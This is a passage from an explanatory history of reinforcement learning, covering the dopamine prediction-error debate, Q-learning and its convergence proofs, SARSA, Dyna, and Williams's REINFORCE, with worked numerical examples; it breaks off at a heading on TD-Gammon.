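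Researchers who knew reinforcement learning recognized the pattern, and Barto and others wrote about it in 1995. Schultz, Dayan and Montague described the match in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997). With a reward of 1 and, for simplicity, no discounting, the TD error δ behaves as follows.

| Situation | δ at the signal | δ when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|
| Juice, before learning | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
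| Juice, after learning | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| No juice, after learning | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 1 = −1 |

After learning, the signal still produces a prediction error because nothing predicts when it will come. A cell that simply encoded pleasure would fire when the juice arrived in both of the first two rows.

The match suggested that the brain might contain something like an actor-critic. In one proposal that Barto describes, the critic is in the ventral striatum and the actor is in the dorsolateral striatum, two parts of a structure deep in the brain. Dopamine would carry the same error to both, as *r̂* does in the pole balancer. This supports the 1983 design more than it supports Klopf's theory, which put the learning mechanism inside each neuron. But Barto also points to a 2018 experiment by Vivek Athalye and colleagues, who triggered dopamine activity in mice whenever a chosen group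 of neurons produced a target pattern, and found that the pattern became more frequent. Klopf's is one of several theories that would explain this result.

In 2013, Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues used a version of Kamin's experiment to test whether animals learn from the dopamine signal, which recordings alone could not show. Their rats already knew one cue for sugar water, so they should have learned nothing about a second cue. They did learn about it when the researchers used light to activate their dopamine cells as the sugar water arrived, apparently because the artificial burst replaced the surprise that the expected sugar water no longer caused.

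Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson objected in 1998 that dopamine makes an animal want a reward but is not needed for liking it or learning about it. Rats with almost no dopamine still reacted normally to pleasant tastes and could still learn to dislike one. The Steinberg result shows that dopamine can drive some learning, but not that all learning needs it, so both sides may be partly right. Peter Redgrave and colleagues objected in 1999 that the burst comes about a tenth of a second after an event, often before the animal has turned its eyes to see what it was. Schultz later replied that the response has two parts. The early part reacts to almost any noticeable event, and only the later part reflects value.

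Another difficulty was how the dopamine response moves from the reward to the signal during learning. With λ at 0, the error should move back through the interval one time step at a time. Wei-Xing Pan and colleagues looked for this in rats in 2005 and did not find it. Early in training, the dopamine cells responded to both the signal and the reward, but not in between. A model with long eligibility traces reproduced their data, because a trace can carry the error back to the signal in one jump. In 2022, Ryunosuke Amo and colleagues reported a gradual backward shift in mice, so TD(λ) can fit both studies, but only with different values of λ.

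In 2019 Barto called it almost universally accepted that dopamine bursts convey errors in the prediction of reward, but he said only that these might be TD errors. In 2022 Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues rejected both claims. They proposed instead that an animal that receives a reward looks back for events that preceded it more often than expected by chance, and that dopamine marks events whose causes are worth finding. When they gave mice sugar water at random times, the dopamine response to it grew with experience. If dopamine conveyed prediction errors, the response should, if anything, have shrunk as the mice came to expect sugar water in that place.

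Lechen Qian, Naoshige Uchida and colleagues replied with an experiment published in 2025. Their mice learned that an odour predicted water, and then received extra water between trials. The mice's dopamine response to the odour weakened if the extra water came without warning, but did not change if another odour announced it. The backward-looking model predicted a weaker response in both cases. A TD model matched both results, provided that it represented the time between trials correctly.

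That condition is the weak point of the reply, because the TD error depends on what counts as a state. Researchers cannot observe the states an animal's brain uses, so they can often make the theory fit the data by assuming different ones. Qian and colleagues reduced this freedom by training neural networks with TD learning, and the networks developed representations like the one that had worked best. Namboodiri's group has since found that mice learn more from each reward when rewards are further apart. When the interval was ten times as long, the mice needed about a tenth as many rewards to learn. A TD rule with a fixed step size per trial would not produce this result, but Sutton's derivation does not determine how large the step size should be.

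## Q-learning joins learning to dynamic programming, 1977 to 1996

Temporal-difference learning could estimate from experience how good a policy was, but it had no rule for finding the best one. Dynamic programming had such a rule but needed a model. The two can be combined because a single experience gives a noisy but unbiased estimate of the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, so an agent with enough experience can do dynamic programming without knowing any probabilities.

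### Samples in place of averages

In the workshop example, γ is 0.8, and the true values are 30 for a good machine and 20 for a worn one. Running a good machine is worth 10 + 0.8 × 30 = 34 if it stays good and 10 + 0.8 × 20 = 26 if it wears out. These outcomes are equally likely, so their average is 30, as the Bellman equation requires. An owner who doesn't know the probabilities sees only one outcome at a time. Each differs from the true value by 4, but the errors cancel on average. If the owner moves the estimate only a tenth of the way towards each result, it changes from 30 to 30.4 or 29.6 and stays close to the true value.

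Barto and colleagues used this substitution in 1989 to derive the TD rule from the Bellman equation for a fixed policy. They took the difference between the two sides of the equation. To turn it into the TD error, they replaced the expected reward with the actual reward, and the average value of the possible next states with the value of the state the agent reached.

Finding the best policy is harder, because the Bellman equation for *V* averages over the outcomes of each action before taking the maximum. Taking the maximum of single samples gives the wrong answer. Suppose two actions each give a reward of +1 or −1 with equal probability, so both are worth 0. If each action is sampled once, the larger reward is +1 three-quarters of the time, so it averages 0.5 instead of 0.

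### Werbos's critic networks

As far as Barto and colleagues knew, Paul Werbos was the first to suggest TD-like methods as a form of dynamic programming. He did so in a 1977 *General Systems Yearbook* paper whose title refers to forecasting methods for "global crisis warning and models of intelligence". In *New Designs for Universal Stability in Classical Adaptive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, Werbos dates the design to his thesis proposal of September 1972.

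He called the method heuristic dynamic programming. It replaces the table of values with a function *J* with adjustable weights, such as a neural network. After each step, the learner changes the weights to bring *J*(*s*) closer to *r* + γ*J*(*s′*), so that *J* comes to approximately satisfy the Bellman equation. The critic in the 1983 pole balancer made essentially the same correction.

This critic can learn without a model, but the usual way of improving the controller in Werbos's design requires one. The learner uses the model to work out how a small change in the action would alter the next state, then works out how that would alter *J*, and combines the two slopes with the chain rule. In a related method, dual heuristic programming, the critic estimates the slopes of *J* instead of *J* itself. Learning these slopes, which Pontryagin's variables ψᵢ represent along an optimal path, also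 requires a model. However, Thaddeus Shannon, of Portland State University, found that partial, approximate and even purely qualitative models were enough to design successful controllers.

### Watkins's thesis

Watkins came to the problem from psychology. In *Turing Award 2025* he calls himself a thoroughly unsuccessful graduate student at King's College, Cambridge, where he spent 1982 to 1985 trying to formalize Jean Piaget's theories of how children's intelligence develops. He left for the Philips research laboratory in Surrey, which sent him to a machine-learning workshop in Irvine, California, in 1987. Bored during one talk, he interrupted to ask whether the speaker had worked on animal learning. The speaker replied that it had all been done, then continued the talk.

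Watkins realized that this was untrue, and that animals might be easier to study than children had been. Sutton liked the question, and in the coffee break he introduced himself and gave Watkins some of his papers, including the one on pole balancing that prompted the search for a theory. Watkins says he was lucky to find Bellman and Dreyfus's textbook, then 25 years old, and that he found it because a company library was small and a little out of date.

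Watkins came to see reinforcement learning as dynamic programming that an agent carries out incrementally while exploring an MDP. The actor-critic fitted this description, but so did a family of other methods, and he settled on the simplest. Barto, who was on sabbatical at King's in the spring of 1989, commented on a draft, as did Sutton, and agreed to be the external examiner. Barto would soon return to the United States, so Watkins had a deadline, and he submitted his thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards*, in May. It describes a range of algorithms and sketches a proof that one of them, Q-learning, converges.

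### Learning the values of actions

Q-learning avoids the problem with the maximum by storing a value for each action in each state. The best possible values satisfy their own version of the Bellman equation:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *p*(*s′*, *r* | *s*, *a*) [*r* + γ max over *a′* of *Q*(*s′*, *a′*)].

The maximum is now inside the average. It compares the stored values of the actions available in the next state, so the agent can compute it as soon as it gets there. Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh, in *Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, put the link to dynamic programming exactly: the quantity *r* + γ max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) is an unbiased estimate of the update that value iteration would make. Q-learning moves the old value a fraction α of the way towards it:

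*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α[*r* + γ max over *a′* of *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)].

The name comes only from Watkins's choice of letter, as Sutton, Barto and Williams noted in *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control* (1992).

Storing action values also lets the agent choose an action without a model. If a machine's owner knows only that a good machine is worth 30 and a worn one 20, deciding whether to repair a worn machine also requires knowing what a repair costs and how often it works. If the owner instead knows that repairing a worn machine is worth 20 and running it is worth 18, comparing those two values is enough. However, the table is larger because it needs an entry for every combination of state and action.

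The pole balancer's critic evaluated the policy the actor was following, including its random pushes. Q-learning is off-policy, meaning it learns about one policy while the agent follows another. Its update uses the highest estimated value among the next state's actions, whichever action the agent takes there. The agent can therefore explore without lowering its estimates of what the best policy would earn.

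### Why the learner has to explore

Suppose the owner of a good machine starts with every *Q* value at zero and a step size of 0.1. The owner runs the machine until it wears out, runs it once more, and then repairs it.

| State and action | Reward | Next state | Estimate from this step | New *Q* | True *Q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good, run | 10 | worn | 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 10 | 1 | 30 |
| worn, run | 2 | worn | 2 + 0.8 × 0 = 2 | 0.2 | 18 |
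| worn, repair | −4 | good | −4 + 0.8 × 1 = −3.2 | −0.32 | 20 |

For a worn machine, the estimates wrongly favour running it over repairing it, because the owner has paid the full cost of the repair but has hardly begun to learn what a good machine is worth.

More experience won't correct the mistake if the owner always takes the action with the higher estimate. The machine will soon wear out again, and the owner will keep running it. The estimate for running it will rise towards 10, its value if the owner never repairs, while the estimate for repairing will stay at −0.32, since only another repair could change it. The owner will earn 2 per step forever, but could earn about 5.33 per step with the best policy.

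Now suppose the owner picks an action at random one time in ten. While running looks better, a worn machine still gets a repair about once in 20 steps. Each repair leads to an average of two runs of a good machine, and these runs raise the estimate for a good machine. Once that estimate passes 17.5, a repair appears to be worth more than −4 + 0.8 × 17.5 = 10, the most that running a worn machine can seem to be worth under the old policy. After enough repairs, the estimate for repairing a worn machine exceeds the estimate for running it, and the owner usually chooses to repair.

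High starting values also make an agent explore, because trying an action lowers its estimate and makes the others look better. If every *Q* starts at 50, running a worn machine lowers the estimate for running it to 49.2, so the owner tries a repair next, which lowers the estimate for repair to 48.6. Watkins points out that this works well in a very small problem but makes an agent "pathologically exploratory" in a large one.

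He illustrates the opposite difficulty with a 500-by-500 grid in which the agent must reach a target and avoid a region of negative rewards. The starting values are too low, and the agent acts at random one time in ten. High values spread back from the target slowly, and halfway through learning they have spread unevenly, along routes the agent found by chance. The agent also has what he calls path habits, meaning that it keeps using poor routes it happened to find early.

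### The convergence theorem

Peter Dayan, then a graduate student at Edinburgh, wrote to Watkins to point out that the proof in the thesis did not establish convergence with probability one. They published a corrected version together. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that every *Q*(*s*, *a*) converges to its true value with probability one under these conditions:

- The numbers of states and actions are finite, and the agent stores each *Q*(*s*, *a*) separately in a table.
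- The rewards are bounded, and γ is less than 1.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- For each state and action, the step sizes lie between 0 and 1 and add up to infinity, but their squares have a finite sum.

The step sizes ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on meet the last condition. If step sizes shrink too quickly, the estimate can't fully correct a bad starting value. With ¼, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the starting value would remain forever. If they stay constant, their squares add up to infinity and the estimates keep fluctuating, as the owner's would with a step size of 0.1.

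Watkins and Dayan conceded that trying every action in every state infinitely often is a strong requirement. But they argued that no method could guarantee the best policy in a random environment with less, since even a thousand failures of an action may be bad luck. Each experience can start in a different state from the one where the last ended.

Their proof represents the agent's past as a card game. Each card records one experience: the state, action, reward, next state and step size. The latest card is on top, and the bottom card lists the starting values. To play an action in a state, the player searches down the deck for the first card with that state and action, then tosses a coin whose probability of heads is the card's step size. On heads, the player receives the card's reward and moves to its next state, keeping only the older cards. On tails, the player looks further down for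 another match. If the player reaches the bottom card, they collect the starting value for that state and action, and the game ends.

The owner's three experiences make a deck of three cards, with the repair card on top, and the chance of heads is 0.1. A player who chooses to repair a worn machine has a 10% chance of receiving a reward of −4 and moving to a good machine with the two older cards. Running the good machine then has a 10% chance of yielding a reward of 10, so running it is worth 1. The repair is therefore worth 0.1 × (−4 + 0.8 × 1) = −0.32, which equals the *Q* that the owner had learned.

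In general, after *n* experiences, the values in the Q-learning table are the best possible values in the game with *n* cards. The rest of the proof shows that the game comes to resemble the real process. With a deep deck and small step sizes, each play draws on many past experiences, so the probabilities and average rewards in the game approach the real ones. The player could still run out of cards, but with a deep enough deck this almost never happens before discounting has made later rewards negligible. The best values in the game must therefore approach the best values in the real process.

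The theorem covers only updates that use a single reward. Watkins's thesis also allowed the agent to add up several rewards before relying on an estimate, as in *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + γ³*V*(*s*₃). For a fixed policy, the average of this sum is a better estimate than the current *V*, because its largest error is at most γ³ times that of *V*, or about 0.51 times when γ is 0.8. But in Q-learning, the later rewards may come from exploratory actions that the best policy would never take.

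### Noise and the largest error

By 1994 two groups had found proofs that used stochastic approximation instead of the card game. Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro founded this theory in 1951 for solving equations from noisy measurements. Tsitsiklis (1994), in *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning*, called the card-game argument very clever but noted that it ran into difficulties when some of its assumptions were weakened.

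The existing theory did not fit either, because it usually measured progress by a smooth quantity such as the ordinary distance from the solution, which is the square root of the sum of the squared errors. A sweep of value iteration is guaranteed to reduce the largest error but not this distance. Suppose ten states all lead to the first of them, whose value is wrong by 1, while the other nine values are right. After a sweep with γ = 0.8, all ten values are wrong by 0.8. The largest error has fallen from 1 to 0.8, but the distance has risen from 1 to about 2.5.

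Jaakkola and colleagues extended the theory to updates that reduce the largest error. In outline, if each noisy update would on average reduce that error by a fixed factor, and the noise grows no faster than the errors themselves, then suitable step sizes make the errors shrink to zero. TD(λ) meets the same conditions, so the theorem covers both it and Q-learning. The theorem also gave the first proof of convergence for the version of TD(λ) that updates its predictions during a sequence instead of at the end.

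Tsitsiklis removed other restrictions. The random costs no longer had to be bounded, and the choice of which action to try could depend on past experience, as it does when an agent uses its own estimates to explore. Several processors could share the work even if some used outdated values. For problems without discounting, Watkins and Dayan had assumed that every policy eventually reaches an end state. Tsitsiklis did not need this assumption, which fails in a maze where a bad policy can send the agent in circles forever.

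None of these theorems shows how long convergence takes. Qu and Wierman (2020) later bounded the speed of convergence for an agent that learns from one continuous run, in *Finite-Time Analysis of Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning*.

### SARSA

Gavin Rummery and Mahesan Niranjan of Cambridge described an on-policy relative of Q-learning in 1994, and Sutton later gave it the name SARSA. The name lists what each update uses: state, action, reward, next state and next action. The rule is

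*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α[*r* + γ*Q*(*s′*, *a′*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)],

where *a′* is the action the agent actually takes next, even if it is a random one. SARSA thus learns the value of the policy it follows, exploration included.

The difference can change which action looks best. Suppose one route always gives a reward of 8, while another leads to a junction where one turn gives 10 and the other gives −100. With no discounting, Q-learning values the second route at 10 and ranks it higher. If the agent chooses at random one time in ten, it takes the wrong turn 5% of the time, so SARSA values the second route at 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 and ranks the first higher. SARSA's choice brings more reward while the agent keeps exploring, but Q-learning's is better once exploration stops. When the values are stored in a table, SARSA also converges to the best policy if the agent explores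 less and less but never stops trying any action.

### Dyna

Control engineers already had methods for systems with unknown probabilities. Sutton and colleagues explained Q-learning to them at the American Control Conference in 1991 by contrasting direct and indirect methods. An indirect method estimates a model and computes the best policy from it. In the workshop, the owner would count how often a good machine wears out, put that frequency into the Bellman equation and solve the equation again after every step. Q-learning is direct because it changes one number per step and never estimates the probabilities. The choice of method matters little where computing a policy from a model is easy, as in many linear problems, but in large nonlinear problems Q-learning needs far less computation.

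However, Q-learning uses each experience once and then discards it. In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Sutton proposed a compromise called Dyna. The agent learns from each real step and uses it to update a model. It then takes some imaginary steps in the model and learns from them with the same rule.

Sutton tested an actor-critic version on a maze of 6 by 9 cells, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. With no imaginary steps, the agent learned the right move in only one more cell on each early trip, starting next to the goal. With 100 imaginary steps for every real one, planning spread the result of the first success through most of the maze before the second trip ended, and the agent had usually found the shortest path by its fourth trip.

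A learned model can also become wrong. In another experiment, Sutton blocked the short path after 1,000 steps and opened a longer one. The actor-critic version almost stopped earning rewards, but the two versions that used Q-learning found the new path after about 800 steps. In a third experiment, he opened a shortcut and left the old path clear, so the agent could keep using the old path without noticing the change. The only version that found the shortcut added a bonus to the reward for each action, proportional to the square root of the time since the agent had last tried it. The bonus slightly reduced the agent's reward while the maze stayed the same, because the agent kept checking paths that had not changed.

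Watkins and Dayan saw direct and indirect methods as two ends of a range. An agent that remembers its experiences can learn from each of them more than once. If it repeats them without limit, it learns the best policy for the observed frequencies, which may be badly wrong early on. This result is like that of Sutton's repeated random walks.

### Who joined the two fields?

Sutton and Barto date the full union of learning and dynamic programming to Watkins's thesis, while control theorists describe it more as an advance in approximation. In a 1996 book, Dimitri Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis, who had both worked on dynamic programming with many processors, called the combination of dynamic programming and neural networks "neuro-dynamic programming". In an overview titled *Neuro-Dynamic Programming*, Bertsekas presents it as a set of suboptimal methods that replace the exact cost function with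 an approximate score, which may come from a neural network, simulation or both. The controller chooses the action with the lowest expected sum of the immediate cost and the next state's score. In this view, the main obstacle is Bellman's curse of dimensionality, and learning from experience is one way around it.

Warren Powell, who came from operations research, gives Werbos a larger part. In *The communities of sequential decision problems*, a page on his website, he traces approximate dynamic programming to Werbos's 1974 work on training neural networks and writes that control engineers and computer scientists began to mix in the 1990s. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, write that temporal-difference learning came first and that researchers soon connected it to adaptive control and approximate dynamic programming. They also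 write that ideas about dopamine inspired temporal-difference learning, but it came before those ideas.

These accounts differ mostly over what counts as joining learning to dynamic programming. If it means learning a function that approximately satisfies the Bellman equation, Werbos and Witten had both published the idea by 1977. If it means building an agent that starts without a model and provably finds the best policy, Watkins began the work, and it was completed only with the 1992 proof. The second standard better explains why the field changed when it did, because Q-learning gave researchers a simple rule, a guarantee and a common framework in the MDP. However, Watkins and Dayan credit Long-Ji Lin with developing Q-learning independently, and Sutton and colleagues mention a similar 1989 method by A. Jalali and M. Ferguson that still needed a model.

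The guarantee applied only when the values were stored in a table, while Werbos, Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis were most interested in problems too large for one. Watkins had already shown in his thesis that Q-learning may fail to converge when the values are stored in other ways. Werbos also wrote that approximate dynamic programming includes some but not all reinforcement learning. An agent can adjust its policy directly from the rewards, as MENACE did with its beads, without estimating values or using the Bellman equation.

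## Williams and learning a policy directly, 1985 to 1992

Michie's MENACE improved its policy by gaining and losing beads, without estimating the value of any position. But nobody had shown that such a method moves towards a better policy, and MENACE needed a separate box for every position. In the 1980s researchers applied the same idea to neural networks, adjusting weights instead of beads. Ronald Williams, who co-wrote the 1986 backpropagation paper, worked out the mathematics that justified the approach.

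### Training hidden units with reward

Before backpropagation spread, training with reward was one of the few methods that worked for networks with hidden layers, because it doesn't require a desired output for each hidden unit. Each unit fires (outputs 1) with a probability *p* that depends on the weighted sum of its inputs, and otherwise stays silent (outputs 0). All the units then receive the same reward. If the reward tends to be higher when a unit fires on a certain input than when it stays silent, the unit should fire more often on that input.

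In 1985 Barto and P. Anandan published a rule for such units, the associative reward-penalty rule. If *y* is the unit's output and *x* is one of its inputs, the weight on that input changes by

Δ*w* = ρ(*y* − *p*)*x* after a success

Δ*w* = λρ(1 − *y* − *p*)*x* after a failure,

where ρ is a step size and λ is a number between 0 and 1 (it has nothing to do with the λ of TD(λ)). Success makes the unit more likely to repeat its output, and failure makes it more likely to do the opposite. Suppose a unit that fires with probability 0.7 has just fired. The bracket is +0.3 after a success and −0.7 after a failure. Unlike the older learning automata, this rule lets the choice of action depend on the input. Barto and Anandan proved that it performs optimally in a certain sense, though Anderson points out that the proof requires a reward of exactly 0 or 1.

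In his 1986 thesis, Anderson tested the rule on a task that no single unit can solve. The network receives six binary inputs, which gives 64 possible patterns. The first two inputs form an address that selects one of the other four, and the network must output the value of the selected input. The output unit learned from its own errors, and Anderson compared eleven ways of training the four hidden units. The table gives averages over 30 runs for five of these methods.

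| Method for the hidden units | Errors in 300,000 steps | Patterns wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1,962 | 0.00 |
| Reward-penalty, with idle units redirected | 7,411 | 0.08 |
| Reward-penalty | 15,725 | 0.01 |
| Reward minus predicted reward | 48,754 | 3.36 |
| Unguided random search | 115,062 | 17.0 |

Pure guessing would make about 150,000 errors. Reward could therefore train hidden units reliably, but with eight times as many errors as backpropagation. When a hidden unit learns from reward, its own small effect is obscured by the random choices of all the other units, whereas backpropagation calculates that effect from the weights. The second method in the table, Anderson's own, took hidden units that had little influence on the output and moved their weights towards inputs on which the network was failing. Anderson warned that he had tried only one task and had tuned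 each method by hand.

### Backpropagation inside an actor-critic

Since backpropagation had done best, Anderson wanted to use it in problems with delayed reward. The desired output is unknown in these problems, so he computed each network's output error from the actor-critic's TD error δ instead. The critic's output error was δ. The actor's was δ(*a* − *p*), where *p* was its probability of pushing right and *a* was 1 if it pushed right and 0 if it pushed left. Backpropagation then carried each error back to that network's hidden units.

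Suppose the actor pushes right with probability 0.9. If it pushes right and δ is +0.3, the error is 0.3 × 0.1 = +0.03. If it pushes left and δ is again +0.3, the error is 0.3 × (−0.9) = −0.27. This shift towards pushing left is much larger because a good result has more effect when the action was unlikely.

In *Strategy Learning with Multilayer Connectionist Representations* (1987), Anderson compared this system on the pole-balancing task with one that had no hidden units. Both received the four raw measurements. Random pushes kept the pole up for about 12 steps, and the system without hidden units kept it up for about 16. The system with hidden units averaged 120,000 steps by the end of the runs.

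The critic accounts for most of the difference. Its prediction should be highest when the pole is upright and lower when the pole leans either way, but a weighted sum of the measurements cannot rise and then fall. In the thesis, an actor without hidden units still learned to balance the pole if its critic had them, though more slowly. The Tower of Hanoi gave a similar result. With hidden units in the critic, nine of ten runs ended with a seven-move solution, the shortest possible with three discs, and without them none did.

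Anderson had chosen these errors by analogy with supervised learning, and he did not try to prove that they improved the policy. But a note in his thesis mentions that Williams had just proved a similar result for a simpler rule, the reward-penalty rule with λ set to 0, which learns only from success. Williams showed that the rule's average change to the weights follows the slope of expected reward.

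### Deriving REINFORCE

Williams developed this result in technical reports from 1986 to 1988, and most readers learned of it from *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992). The paper describes a family of rules he called REINFORCE.

The simplest case is a single decision. Let π(*a*) be the probability that the policy chooses action *a*, let θ be one of the policy's weights, and let *q*(*a*) be the average return after action *a*. The expected return is

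*J* = Σ π(*a*) *q*(*a*),

where the sum runs over all actions. Changing θ alters how often the agent takes each action but not what happens afterwards, so only π(*a*) has a slope:

∂*J*/∂θ = Σ *q*(*a*) ∂π(*a*)/∂θ.

An agent that knew this slope could improve its policy by moving θ a small distance along it. But it doesn't know *q*(*a*), and the sum includes actions it has not taken. Williams's method multiplies and divides each term by π(*a*):

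∂*J*/∂θ = Σ π(*a*) × [*q*(*a*) × (1/π(*a*)) ∂π(*a*)/∂θ].

The value of the square bracket for each action now counts in proportion to how often the agent takes that action. The sum is therefore an average over the agent's own behaviour, and the agent can sample it simply by acting. By the chain rule, (1/π(*a*)) ∂π(*a*)/∂θ is the slope of the logarithm of π(*a*), which gives

∂*J*/∂θ = the expected value of *G* × ∂ln π(*a*)/∂θ,

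where *G* is the return the agent actually receives. A single action and its return thus provide a noisy but unbiased estimate of the slope. Dividing by π(*a*) compensates for how rarely some actions occur. An action that the agent takes one time in ten leads to few updates, so each one has to count for more.

The agent needs no model for this. The slope of ln π(*a*) depends only on the agent's own policy, which has a known formula, and the environment affects the update only through the return. Werbos's usual design needed a model to trace the effects of a small change in an action. REINFORCE changes the probabilities of actions instead, so it also works when actions can't be changed by small amounts, as in the choice between running a machine and repairing it.

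The full rule is

Δθ = α(*G* − *b*) ∂ln π(*a*)/∂θ,

and its name is an acronym: "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility". The reward increment is the change in the weight, and the nonnegative factor is the step size α. The offset reinforcement is the return minus a number *b*, the baseline. The characteristic eligibility is the slope of the log-probability, which gives the direction in which the weight must move to make the action more likely. A return above the baseline moves the weight in that direction, and a return below it moves the weight the other way.

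For the owner of a worn machine, let the probability of repair be *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). With θ at 0, *p* is 0.5. The slope of the log-probability works out as 1 − *p* if the owner repairs the machine and −*p* if the owner runs it. Suppose the owner repairs it, the return turns out to be 24, the baseline is 20 and the step size is 0.1. Then

Δθ = 0.1 × (24 − 20) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.2,

so θ becomes 0.2 and the probability of repair rises to about 0.55. The owner has not estimated the value of running the machine, and needs no such estimate.

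### Why a baseline helps

The baseline has no effect on the average update as long as it doesn't depend on the action taken. It contributes −α*b* ∂ln π(*a*)/∂θ to each update, and the average of the slope is

Σ π(*a*) × (1/π(*a*)) ∂π(*a*)/∂θ = Σ ∂π(*a*)/∂θ = ∂(Σ π(*a*))/∂θ = 0,

because the probabilities always add up to 1 and the slope of a constant is zero. When *p* is 0.5, for example, the two slopes are +0.5 and −0.5 and occur equally often.

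Individual updates, however, depend heavily on the baseline. Suppose the owner follows the best policy after this decision, so the average return is 20 for repairing the machine and 18 for running it. If every return equalled its average, θ would change as follows.

| Baseline | After repairing | After running | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.00 | −0.90 | +0.05 |
| 19 | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
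| 20 | 0.00 | +0.10 | +0.05 |
| 100 | −4.00 | +4.10 | +0.05 |

With a baseline of 0, each update is about 20 times as large as the average update, and half of them go the wrong way. With a baseline of 19 and no random wear on the machine, every update is exactly right. Real returns vary because the machine wears out at random, and no fixed baseline removes that noise. Even with that noise, the random error in the average update becomes as small as the average itself after about 18 decisions with a baseline of 19, compared with about 380 with a baseline of 0.

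The table also shows that if all returns are positive and the baseline is 0, whatever the owner does becomes more likely, including running the machine. After a chance series of runs, the owner may hardly ever try a repair again. Williams pointed out that when each action's return is fixed, a baseline between the two returns prevents this, because every update then makes the better action more likely.

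Michie's noughts-and-crosses program had already used the average of past results as a baseline. Sutton studied the idea in his 1984 thesis as "reinforcement comparison", and it did better than every other method he tried on problems with immediate reward. A running average of past rewards is easy to compute, but it doesn't give the least noise. If the owner already repairs nine times in ten, the average return is 19.8, while the best baseline is 18.2. Running the machine is now the rare action with the steep slope, so most of the noise comes from it, and the baseline should be close to its return. The least-noise baseline is harder to estimate than the average, and when Peter Dayan tested it in 1990, he found that it sped up learning only slightly.

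### Inside a network

REINFORCE combines easily with backpropagation. For a logistic output unit like the owner's, the slope of the log-probability with respect to the weighted sum is *a* − *p*, where *a* is 1 or 0. A supervised learner trained to maximize the probability of the correct answer *d* uses *d* − *p*. REINFORCE therefore uses the action taken in place of the correct answer and multiplies the difference by *G* − *b*, which is negative when the action turned out badly.

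When only the output units are random, an ordinary backward pass computes the slope of ln π(*a*) with respect to every weight in the hidden layers. The agent has no model of the environment, so it has to learn about it by sampling, but it has access to its own network and can use the chain rule there. This avoids much of the noise in the reward-penalty networks.

Williams also covered actions that can take any value, such as the angle of a steering wheel. The policy draws the action from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the slopes of the log-probability are

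(*a* − μ)/σ² for μ, and ((*a* − μ)² − σ²)/σ³ for σ.

When an action does better than the baseline, μ moves towards it. σ shrinks if the action was within one standard deviation of the mean and grows if it was further away, so the agent learns how widely to explore as well as what to do. But Williams found that with positive rewards and a baseline of 0, σ could shrink to zero before μ had reached a local maximum of expected reward. Q-learning has no equally simple way of handling continuous actions, because its update needs the highest *Q* among infinitely many of them.

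### Whole episodes

Delayed reward requires one more step. The probability of a whole episode is the product of the policy's probabilities for each action and the environment's probabilities for each reward and next state. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The environment's terms do not contain θ, so their slopes are zero, and what remains is

Δθ = α(*G* − *b*) Σ ∂ln π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ)/∂θ,

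where the sum runs over the steps of the episode. Williams reached the same rule by imagining a separate copy of the network for each time step. The agent needs only one running total per weight, which it multiplies by *G* − *b* when the episode ends. It never has to estimate the environment's probabilities, however long the delay.

The weakness is that every action in the episode gets the same credit. If a pole falls after 500 pushes because of one bad push, and the return is below the baseline, all 500 become less likely. The good pushes become more likely again only because they also occur in better episodes. MENACE had the same fault. An actor-critic avoids it because the critic evaluates each push separately. Williams saw a partial remedy for tasks with rewards along the way, though he left out the details. An action cannot affect a reward that came before it, so each reward should count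 only towards earlier actions.

### What Williams proved, and why few people used it

Williams proved that the average update never points in a direction that lowers expected reward. If all the weights have the same step size, the average update equals that step size times the gradient, which lists the slope of expected reward with respect to each weight. He proved both results for single decisions and for whole episodes.

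Williams did not prove that the weights converge, or that they converge on a good policy if they do. One special case of REINFORCE is a two-action learning automaton that raises the probability of a rewarded action, as in the psychologists' rule of the 1950s, and ignores failures. With probability one, it ends up always choosing the same action. On average it always moves towards the better action, but it has some chance of ending on the worse one. Williams compared this to a random walk that drifts to one side but can still run into the barrier on the other. He conjectured that REINFORCE methods in general usually reach a local maximum, with a small chance of getting stuck elsewhere.

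A local maximum can be a poor result, since it only has to be better than nearby policies. In experiments in 1991, Williams and Jing Peng found that REINFORCE tended to stop at such points. One variant added a bonus for entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the actions are, and did especially well on some problems. In other tests, the obvious choices of reward produced false maxima, and Williams often had to design the reward carefully before REINFORCE found a solution. The reward-penalty rule generally succeeded even with the simpler rewards.

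Williams also called REINFORCE generally very slow, even when it succeeded, and the version for whole episodes especially slow. His paper appeared in the same journal and year as Watkins and Dayan's proof that Q-learning finds the best policy, at least when it uses a table. Williams described the usual approach to delayed rewards as combining a learner for immediate reward with a temporal-difference critic. In their 1992 overview for control engineers, Sutton and colleagues, including Williams, named actor-critic learning and Q-learning as the two main types of algorithm and did not mention REINFORCE.

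REINFORCE attracted little interest in the 1990s, though it later became a starting point for methods that train language models. Sutton (1999) proved the policy gradient theorem and wrote in the same paper that REINFORCE learned much more slowly than methods with value functions. He thought rapid learning probably required a learned value function to reduce the noise in the gradient.

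## TD-Gammon, 1989 to 2002

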